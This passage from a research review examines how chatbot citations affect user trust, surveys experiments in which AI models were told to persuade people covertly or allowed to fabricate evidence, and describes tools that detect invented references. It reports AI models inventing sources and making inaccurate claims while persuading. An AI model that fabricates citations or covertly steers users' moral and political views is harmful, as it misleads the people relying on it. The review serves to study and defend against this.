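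Much of the penalty for random citations may reflect chance differences between the groups of participants. People checked the links in only 193 of 1,976 answers, and an unchecked random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. If the whole penalty came from the checked answers, they would have to score nearly three points lower, but answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a number in brackets raises trust slightly, because that was all most participants saw.

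People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. Participants chose whether to check, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Someone who finds an answer implausible has more reason to look at its sources, so the doubt may have come first. Ding and colleagues expected this pattern based on the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, which suggests that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

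Seeing an irrelevant address could also have reduced trust, but people who checked a random link did not trust the chatbot less on later questions. Some checks may have been accidental, since the researchers counted any movement of the mouse over a citation number as a check. To find out how checking affects trust, an experiment would have to choose at random who checks.

### Trust in answers with invented links

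Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral tested false links more directly in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered, randomised experiment on a sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than traditional search, but reference links raised their trust in the AI's answers, even when the links were wrong or invented.

Li and Aral also tried highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in its conclusions. The highlighting made people less willing to trust or share the information whether the confidence shown was high or low, so it gave them little help in telling good claims from bad ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes an earlier study in which numerical confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because users still could not tell which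 of the answers with the same score were wrong.

### When sources help people reject a wrong answer

Two other experiments found that sources can protect people from errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants could consult a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, without knowing that it was right half the time. Some responses included an explanation, three clickable sources or both.

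The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta and how confident they were in their final answer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Theta's response | Agreed, no sources | Agreed, with sources | Confidence, no sources | Confidence, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% | 4.92 | 5.43 |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% | 5.47 | 5.61 |
| Correct, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% | 4.55 | 5.50 |
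| Correct, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% | 5.26 | 5.83 |

Sources made people less likely to accept Theta's wrong answers and more likely to accept its correct ones, whereas explanations increased agreement with both. But sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, even though most of them still gave the wrong answer. A study would have to measure both accuracy and confidence to detect both effects of sources.

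When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Participants chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. Even they repeated Theta's mistake in 63% of their answers.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine AI answers to everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. A third of the answers were accurate, a third contained a minor falsehood and a third contained a major one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and the last group had to run a search themselves.

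Both groups with search results were better at spotting false content. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average accuracy rating for answers with a major falsehood was 3.01 without search results, 2.65 with the fixed results and 2.63 when people searched for themselves. For minor falsehoods, the ratings were 3.66, 3.37 and 3.42. Even with search results, then, readers rated slightly false answers as more accurate than not. Ratings of accurate answers rose only when people searched for themselves, from 3.98 to 4.16.

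Search results also lowered people's opinion of the AI model, from 3.55 to about 3.3 on a 5-point scale. A company that wants users to like its chatbot may therefore have little reason to make errors easier to find.

### Why the experiments disagree

The quality of the sources probably explains most of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, and about 91% of the search results in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues included a correct answer, so a reader could use these sources to discover a mistake. Ding and colleagues used some random links, which had no bearing on the answer. Their relevant links came from searching for the answer's own text, so those pages may have tended to agree with the answer even when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that fake sources could make a response look more trustworthy instead of helping people judge it.

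The studies also differed in how easily people could see the sources. Nahar and colleagues put readable search results next to the answer or required a search, while Ding and colleagues hid even the web address behind a number.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Ding and colleagues asked only about trust and did not record whether the chatbot's answers were correct, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources also raised participants' confidence and their ratings of how well Theta justified its answers, including its wrong ones. The conflict appears only in Kim and colleagues' figures for agreement with wrong answers, which Ding and colleagues did not collect.

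The tasks may also have mattered. Kim and colleagues asked people to find the right answer, which gave them a reason to look closely. Each person also saw some responses with sources and some without, which made missing sources easy to notice. In written comments, 29 participants said they had answered differently from Theta because a response had no sources, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". Ding and colleagues showed each person the same number of citations throughout, so participants couldn't compare responses with and without them.

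One explanation that fits these results is that seeing a citation raises trust, while reading the source can correct a mistake if the source is accurate. An invented citation could then raise trust without giving readers a source that could correct the mistake.

### How often people open the sources

People checked sources most often when a researcher was watching. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people over video as they used ChatGPT and thought aloud. They checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them. In the main experiment, which ran online without an observer, people opened a source in 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Ding and colleagues recorded checks for about 10% of answers with citations, although a check only required moving the mouse over a citation number.

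People click even less in ordinary browsing. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, 58% of whom had made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes its finding that users clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't.

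The 1% figure doesn't show how often people check advice that matters to them. Many searches are for trivial facts, and a person might check a claim by running another search instead of clicking the link. Still, the figures suggest that most readers never open most citations and judge them mostly by how they look.

Chatbot design may contribute to this. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examined 1,517 references from nine AI systems and concluded that the interfaces often present references as "static decorations" rather than as tools for checking. Explanations, which moral advice usually includes, may also discourage checking. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened sources slightly less often when Theta explained its answer, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

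### Older evidence from speeches and articles

Researchers studied the effect of naming sources long before chatbots existed. *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (O'Keefe, 1998) combined experiments that compared a message naming the sources of its information with a version that gave the same information without naming them.

Four of the comparisons, with 553 participants in total, measured credibility and varied only whether the message named its sources. On average, naming sources made the message or its author more credible, with a correlation of 0.169 (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.311). This is about a third of a standard deviation, roughly twice the effect Ding and colleagues found for chatbot answers, but the interval is wide enough that the two effects could be similar. When O'Keefe added six comparisons that also changed other features of the message, the average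 correlation fell to 0.077 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The effect on persuasion was smaller, at 0.073 across the 13 comparisons that changed only whether a message named its sources. This fits the idea that a citation can improve a reader's opinion of a message more than it changes the reader's mind. But the two averages come from different sets of experiments, and their confidence intervals overlap.

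Audiences would probably have respected most of the named sources. The few experiments with weak sources had conflicting results. In a 1978 experiment, citing poor sources seemed to make a message less persuasive than citing none, but in a 1972 experiment it made the message more persuasive. The results for respected sources are probably the better guide to the effect of invented authorities, because a chatbot can present a nonexistent philosopher as eminent, and a reader who doesn't check would have no reason to see the source as weak.

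### What carries over to moral advice

Kim and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues used questions whose answers a web page could confirm, and Nahar and colleagues also left out politics and religion. A reader who looks up the population of South America can see that Theta is wrong about Brazil. A reader who opens *On Liberty* can see that Mill never said what a chatbot attributes to him, but the book can't settle whether the university should let the talk go ahead. Checking sources is therefore less likely to correct bad moral advice than a false fact, while the mere presence of a citation could raise trust in both. If so, the results of Li and Aral, and of Ding and colleagues, are a better guide to moral advice than those of Kim and Nahar and their colleagues.

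Citations may matter less on moral questions. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose facts that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study knew, so participants depended on Theta. But many people already have views on hateful speech, and they may judge a reply by whether they agree with it and barely notice whom it cites.

Ding and colleagues found that participants rated answers to political questions 0.31 points higher than other answers. The researchers suspect that people worded these questions to suit their own views, but they did not test whether citations had a different effect on political questions than on others.

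Moral advice often names a philosopher or a book without giving a link. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study became less confident after some links failed to open or led to irrelevant pages. Readers get no such warning when an answer names an invented philosopher without a link. The messages in O'Keefe's review are closer to this case because they named their sources in words and several were about capital punishment. But people wrote those messages, and readers may not give a chatbot the same credit for naming a source.

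## Whether citations change minds on moral and political questions

A citation can raise readers' trust in an answer without changing their opinion. Research on persuasion by AI provides little evidence about this effect, because most experiments vary the whole argument rather than its sources alone. The arguments themselves clearly have an effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several experiments in which AI models changed people's beliefs at least as much as humans without special expertise did.

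### How information moves political opinion

The largest study of the subject, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants (42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once). Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for an average of about nine minutes, and then rated it again. The models had instructions to persuade participants without revealing that aim.

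The 707 statements were about what policy should be, and some were plainly moral, such as the claim that the UK should strip citizenship from minors who leave to join terrorist organisations. The study therefore measures persuasion on normative claims, although the models were advocating a position, which a chatbot asked for advice is not supposed to do.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Models instructed to rely on facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and those instructed to appeal to the person's own moral values moved them by less than that. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

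The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out every checkable factual claim in more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769 claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

The strategies also differed in tone, structure and how much listening they involved, so the 0.30-point figure is not the effect of adding one more fact to an otherwise identical argument. The correlation between claims and persuasion was high, at 0.77, but very imprecise (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99).

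When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect on their opinions remained.

### Why this does not show that falsehood persuades

A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim for accuracy, and its scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers' scores. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings moved opinions by 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate. The average condition moved them by 9.4 points, with 16% inaccurate.

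The table shows four other comparisons from the study.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasiveness (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.53 |
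| Permission to make up evidence (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The first three rows could mean that false claims persuade people, or that a model runs short of accurate facts when it supplies more of them. Two results favour the second explanation. Once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. In the last row, a model told it could fabricate evidence was no more persuasive than one told to rely on information. With 1,840 people in the first group and 961 in the second, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 0.3.

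The fabrication test is weak, however, because permission to lie raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The two groups therefore heard almost the same amount of falsehood. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that AI models persuade equally well when they lie and when they tell the truth. The test is too weak to establish that, but if it is true, invented sources would need only to be as persuasive as real studies to do harm, since a model can always invent more.

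### Why a factual claim is not a citation

"Rail fares have risen faster than wages" is a factual claim with no source. "A 2019 study found that rail fares have risen faster than wages" adds an appeal to authority. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims whether or not they came with a source, so their figures can't isolate the effect of citing a source. Their accuracy scores also don't separate invented studies from other errors.

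Citations were one part of the information strategy, in which models were told to "cite specific studies and expert opinions", find facts the person was unlikely to know, explain them with analogies and build a logical case. Appeals to authority also appeared in two other strategies, as a suggestion to mention endorsements from respected figures in one and as one of 13 debating techniques in the other. No group received the same argument without the citations.

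The distinction matters most in moral advice. "Kant forbids it" is a checkable claim about Kant, but it gives the reader no new fact about the situation. If people in these experiments changed their minds because they learned facts about rail fares or hospital waiting times, a philosopher's name might be much less persuasive.

### Chatbots barred from using facts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Nature*, tested what happens when a chatbot cannot use evidence. Chatbots argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

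In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The table shows how far participants moved towards the chatbot's candidate on a 100-point scale.

| Candidate the chatbot supported | Ordinary instructions | No facts or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.55 | 2.01 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.15 | 2.51 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.24 | 1.90 |
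| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.17 | 0.40, not significant |

On average, the restricted chatbots had about a third of the effect. The one arguing for Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski.

This is stronger evidence than the count of claims, because the researchers removed the facts deliberately. But the restricted chatbots also had to avoid strategies based on reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of citations. The chatbots presumably stopped naming experts and studies too, but the results don't show how much of the lost persuasion was due to that.

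The chatbots' evidence was not always true. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that it was less accurate when the chatbots supported right-wing positions. They add that this happened despite explicit instructions to remain truthful (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). Nature Asia also notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard.

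Lin and colleagues later surveyed the US participants again and asked what they remembered of the conversation. They found no clear sign that the effect lasted longer in people who remembered something. Their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a difference, but people may keep an opinion after forgetting where it came from.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

Some experiments suggest that people follow moral advice as readily when it gives no reasons as when it does. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl ran two of these, both using a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read advice for or against pushing, written by ChatGPT in December 2022, and then gave their own judgment.

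In the first experiment, published in 2023, the advice always came with an argument. In the second, described in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), some of the 1,269 participants got the advice without an argument. In both, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". The table shows how many participants judged it right to push the stranger.

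| Experiment | Supposed adviser | Argument included | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% |
| First | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% |
| Second | Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Second | Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| Second | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| Second | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect, and adding an argument made no measurable difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people find dilemmas unpleasant and take any advice as an easy way out. Participants did find the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, so an argument can improve people's opinion of advice without changing how many follow it.

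The experiment can't rule out a modest effect of arguments. Each version of the advice had only about 160 readers, so the researchers would probably have missed a difference of less than about 13 percentage points. They also didn't include a group that received no advice, and they measured judgments only once, so the results don't show whether the effect lasted.

This is one of the few experiments to vary authority on a moral question, which it did by attributing some of the advice to a "moral advisor". Participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the advisor's (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6) but followed its advice about as often. This counts against the idea that people need an impressive authority before they accept moral advice. But the label only described who was giving the advice, so the experiment did not test whether quoting Kant would have made ChatGPT more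 influential.

*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reports a similar pattern for health claims. Between 40% and 90% of participants moved towards an AI system's verdict on whether a statement was true, depending on the statement and the kind of feedback. Opinions shifted whether the system gave a good explanation, a poor one or none.

The results of a more recent study, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), conflict with that finding. Moral recommendations from AI influenced people less when they came without reasons, and about as much as social pressure from other humans when they came with reasons. In interviews, many participants who had seen the reasons described the AI as intellectually superior, free of emotional bias, and able to draw on humanity's ethical norms. These participants seem to have treated the model itself as the authority, so citing a named philosopher might have added little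 for them.

In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. The ratings don't show whether the advice changed people's own opinions, or for how long. They also can't isolate the effect of any authority an answer named, because the researchers compared whole answers.

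### When a chatbot argues for a moral theory

The best evidence that AI can change moral opinion beyond a single session comes from Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some moral rules hold whatever the consequences, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being.

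In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

The researchers wanted to measure the two moral outlooks separately, because someone who refuses to harm one person to save five might care a lot about rules or very little about the five. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater benefit, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. If a person rejects the harm in a share *A* of the dilemmas where the theories agree and a share *B* of those where they conflict, the standard formulas are

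utilitarian score = *A* − *B*

deontological score = *B* / (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where the theories agree, and in five of the ten where they conflict, has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of about 0.83. Lyu and colleagues report these scores standardised, so that one unit is roughly the usual spread between people.

| Chatbot | Score it should raise | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
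|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores with no statistically significant change in utilitarian scores, and the utilitarian chatbot did the reverse. After two weeks, about 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained.

Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had absorbed the principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, including in the final test, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts. New dilemmas would have been a better test.

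A second experiment, with 274 Americans, comes closer to this. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated 11 new policies that the chatbots had not mentioned, such as compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. The deontological chatbot seemed to make people less favourable to nearly all the policies by strengthening their attachment to rules, while the utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. This analysis depends on a statistical model of how attitudes influence one another, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the groups' ratings. The experiment also did not follow up with participants.

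Both theories have famous defenders, so a chatbot arguing for one of them could easily mention Kant or Mill, but the main article does not report how often the chatbots did so. The researchers varied the theory but did not compare versions with and without names. Their results therefore show that a sustained moral argument can change opinion, but they do not show that naming an authority can.

### Experiments that vary the authority

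A few experiments come closer to varying an authority, although none compares real sources with invented ones. *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* describes a robot character that discussed COVID-19 rules and vaccines. When people disagreed, the robot tried one of three persuasive techniques, including an appeal to authority. People who heard this appeal later agreed more with the statement it supported than people who did not, while an appeal to popular opinion backfired. Too few people disagreed with the robot for either result to be reliable.

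*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people found the same argument less persuasive when it was attributed to an "AI expert" than to a human expert. The apparent source can therefore matter even when the words stay the same. In the trolley experiments, by contrast, ChatGPT did about as well as a moral advisor. These findings may not conflict, because rating an argument as persuasive is different from changing one's mind.

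In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view of academic economists, and suspicions that it was politically biased made it less persuasive. Every version of the chatbot argued for that view, so the experiment tested the effect of trust in the chatbot, not the effect of the experts' authority. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) covers both factual and opinion questions and varies how detailed and how confident the AI's answer is. Varying the source as well would bring its design close to what is needed to test whether citations change minds.

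### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would give people the same short argument in three versions. The first might be that the university talk should go ahead because students understand their own views better when they hear them challenged. The second would credit this argument to Mill's *On Liberty*, and the third to *The Duty to Hear* by Helena Varnholt, an invented author. Other participants would read three versions of an argument about a factual question. Everyone would give an opinion before reading, just after, and some weeks later, and would separately rate their trust in the answer.

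Mill is famous and Varnholt is not, so a difference between the second and third versions could be due to fame. A fairer comparison would use a real but little-known ethicist instead of Mill. Readers who don't check the source can't tell such a person from Varnholt, so any difference should appear only among those who do. The researchers would need to choose at random who gets the chance to check. Afterwards, they should tell readers of the third version that the source doesn't exist, and they could then see whether opinions move back.

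The experiment would have to be large. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

*σ* is the standard deviation of opinions, and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. With a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale and a difference of 2 points, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4, or 2,450. Testing three versions on two types of question requires six groups of 2,450, or 14,700 people.

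A citation may move opinions by less than two points. To keep the argument identical, the researchers would have to use a fixed text instead of a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a whole 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by only 6.1 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take 9,800 people per group. O'Keefe's review of older experiments suggests a larger effect. Its average correlation of 0.073 between naming sources and persuasion corresponds to nearly 4 points on this scale, and detecting that would take just over 700 people per group.

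Testing whether citations work better on factual questions than on moral ones is harder, because the test compares two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a 2-point gap between them would require about 4,900 people per group.

Adjusting for each participant's first answer would reduce all of these sample sizes. In the Polish election experiment by Lin and colleagues, a statistical model based largely on participants' initial preferences explained 79% of the variation in their final ones. If opinions on the test questions were equally stable, the requirement would fall from 2,450 people per group to about 515. Views on an unfamiliar dilemma are probably less settled than views on a presidential candidate, so the requirement is likely between these two figures.

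## How false citations are detected and prevented

Software can check whether thousands of cited works exist, and some programs now also try to check whether a work supports the claim it is cited for. Researchers have made more progress on checking existence, though mostly with scientific papers, which are easier to trace than works of moral philosophy.

### Checking that a source exists

An existence check has five steps:

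1. *Extract* each citation from the text, including those in running prose, such as "as Kant argues in his essay on lying".
2. *Split* it into author, title, year, publisher or journal, and any identifier such as a DOI.
3. *Look it up* in several databases and then on the open web, because no database is complete.
4. *Compare* it with the closest record, allowing for typing errors, initials and abbreviations.
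5. *Classify* it as found, garbled (a real work with wrong details), absent or unknown.

"Unknown" is easy to overlook. A failed search shows little if the databases would not have held the work in the first place.

Xu and colleagues built a program called CiteVerifier for their audit of conference papers, and Naser wrote another for the audit of ten models. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a third. The programs differ mainly in where they search and how strictly they compare citations with what they find.

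| Checker | Where it searches | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| CiteVerifier (Xu and colleagues) | Its own earlier results, the computing index DBLP, Google Scholar, then the web | A title more than 90% similar |
| Naser's program | CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar | At least 80 points out of 100 for title, authors and year, with 65 to 79 counted as "probable" |
| CiteAudit (Shi and colleagues) | Its own earlier results, Google, then scholarly sites | Every word of the title, plus overlapping authors |

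CiteVerifier measures similarity by counting the letters that would have to change to turn the cited title into the one on record. Under the 90% rule, a long title can differ by one or two words and still match. If every search fails, an AI model splits the reference into its parts again, in case the software misread it, and the search restarts. The final comparison ignores authors, so a citation of *On Liberty* that named James Mill instead of John Stuart Mill would pass.

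Databases can also mislead a checker. Xu and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2018 paper on computer hardware, which was there only because other papers cited it. Under CiteAudit's rules, a match does not count if the only evidence is another paper's reference list.

Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that CiteVerifier had passed, to see what it had missed, and found no errors. But a sample of 400 is too small to rule out an error rate as high as about 0.75%. Across 2.2 million references, that rate would mean some 16,000 missed errors, far more than the 739 that the whole audit confirmed.

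Naser had an AI model with web search recheck 225 references. It classified as real all 75 that scored at least 80 points, 71 of the 75 in the "probable" band, and 8 of the 75 below that band. Of the references that the strict 80-point rule counts as hallucinated, 58% were in the "probable" band. Together, these figures suggest that about 60% of the references counted as hallucinated point to real works, often with wrong details. A checker without a "garbled" class will therefore label many real works as fake.

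Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit on 3,356 references from real manuscripts. It caught 444 of the 467 false ones (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 correct ones (5%). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, working alone, caught 78% of the false references and wrongly flagged 48% of the correct ones. On a second set, where the researchers had made the false references by altering real ones, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 correct references. The researchers describe the results on the two sets as strongly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with the difference between 48% and zero. A checker that does well on clean test data can still fail on the inconsistently written references found in real manuscripts.

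Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor check. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them invalid, the average accuracy was 38%, worse than random guessing. The models had web search turned on, but Shi and colleagues suspect that models don't reliably search even when a prompt tells them to. Newer models may do better, but a user still needs to see the record the model found.

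### Checking without looking anything up

In 2023, when many chatbots could not search the web, researchers tried to detect invented references by questioning the model itself. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked a model in three separate sessions who had written a given work, a method borrowed from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their stories. The answers should agree if the model had learned about a real work and differ if the title was invented. The researchers also asked the model ten times whether the work existed.

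On 1,000 computing titles that GPT-4 produced, the author question scored 0.878 and the best version of the direct question scored 0.887, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Combining the two kinds of question worked best.

Asking a model who wrote a cited work can fail to expose a fabrication when the invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors all three times it was asked, because they had written a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Moral advice is prone to the same failure. A model asked who wrote an invented essay on duty and the moral law might well answer "Kant" every time. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that checking a publication index would be more accurate.

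Naser found that a cited work is more likely to exist if several models cite it. Only 16.5% of the titles that just one model gave matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models gave. When the same model was run three times, 88.9% of the references that came up at least twice were real, compared with 28.6% of those that came up only once.

Agreement between models reflects how common a claim is in training data, so it doesn't show that the claim is true. Several models could wrongly agree that Voltaire wrote the famous line about free speech. A filter based on agreement would also discard real books by little-known ethicists.

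Naser also trained a program to spot false references from their wording alone. It scored 0.876 on references from models it had seen in training and 0.834 on average on those from models it had not, with a low of 0.672. Like the probes of a model's internal state, it needs no database. But its warning signs include few authors and no "et al." Philosophers usually write alone, so the program could wrongly flag many genuine references to moral philosophy.

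### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms when invented citations are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 citations are invented, and that a checker catches 95% of the invented ones but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. On average it flags 28.5 invented citations and 48.5 real ones, so only 37% of its 77 flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

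*p* is the share of citations that are invented, *c* is the share of invented citations that the checker catches, and *w* is the share of real citations that it flags as invented. In the table, *c* stays at 95% and *w* at 5%.

| Invented citations | Correct flags per 1,000 citations | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 3% | 28.5 | 48.5 | 37% |
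| 14% | 133 | 43 | 76% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

CiteAudit's real error rates are almost the same as those in this example. In the test by Shi and colleagues, where 14% of the references were false, 75% of its flags were right. At the same error rates, only about 36% of its flags would be right in a set with 3% false references.

When Xu and colleagues used CiteVerifier, it flagged 2,530 references, which research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. Only 29% were invalid, while 51% were genuine and 19% were non-academic sources such as websites. Most of the flags were wrong, even though CiteVerifier had wrongly flagged only about one acceptable reference in 1,200, because invalid references were even rarer than these errors.

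A flag therefore justifies a search by hand, but not an accusation of fabrication. A pass is much more informative, since only one or two of the 923 unflagged citations in the 3% example are invented.

Running a second checker on the flagged citations helps only if it searches a different kind of source. An old book of moral philosophy that is missing from one index of scientific papers may well be missing from another, in which case both checkers would wrongly flag the book as false.

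### Checking that a source supports the claim

A support check starts with the text of the source. The checker finds the passages most relevant to the claim and grades how well they support it.

*SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a program that checks whether a source supports a claim. It splits the source into pieces of about 500 characters, selects up to 15 that resemble the claim in meaning and 15 that share its words, then keeps the best three. A language model reads these and grades the claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. The "partially supported" grade is useful because many citations are neither entirely right nor entirely wrong. For example, if a study found that exercise cut the risk of heart disease by up to 50% in some cases, a claim that exercise guarantees a 50% cut is only partially supported.

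SemanticCite's headline accuracy of 84% overstates how often it grades citations correctly. On a test of about 110 citations, it gave exactly the right grade 66% of the time. The higher figure includes partial credit: a grade that is one step off earns two thirds of a point. On any test without uncertain cases, a program that graded everything "partially supported" would score at least 67%. The "right" grades came from another model, GPT-4.1, so neither figure measures agreement with people. The test covered eight scientific fields and no philosophy.

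*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reads a passage with its citation removed and searches for the paper that the author cited. Using the model DeepSeek-R1, the program found the right paper for 68.1% of 130 excerpts from computing papers, compared with 69.2% for people.

That near tie doesn't show that CiteGuard can judge support as well as people. Several papers may support the same sentence, so choosing a different paper than the author did is not always a mistake. CiteGuard's accuracy also varies by field. With another model, Kimi-K2, it was 59.7% on the computing excerpts but 28.3% on a small set from biomedicine.

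Choi and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge citations without searching. It accepted only 16% to 17% of the correct citations when it saw a paper's abstract, and 36% to 38% when it saw the full text. It accepted no incorrect citations. It rejected correct ones partly because of small differences in terminology, which are also common between a philosopher's own words and a modern summary.

In the HalluHard test of difficult questions, an AI judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. This is the best figure for agreement with people, but it is well below the accuracy assumed in the base-rate example. False alarms are less of a problem here, though, because citations that don't support their claims are far more common than invented ones. Haan cites an average error rate of 25% in leading science journals. If a checker caught 95% of those errors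 and wrongly flagged 5% of sound citations, 86% of its flags would be right.

### Checking a quotation

A direct quotation should be easier to test, because its exact words have to appear somewhere. A checker can standardize spelling and punctuation, search the source for a distinctive phrase, and then read the surrounding passage to see who is speaking and whether the quotation leaves out a qualification. Programs that check verses of the Qur'an start with the same kind of search.

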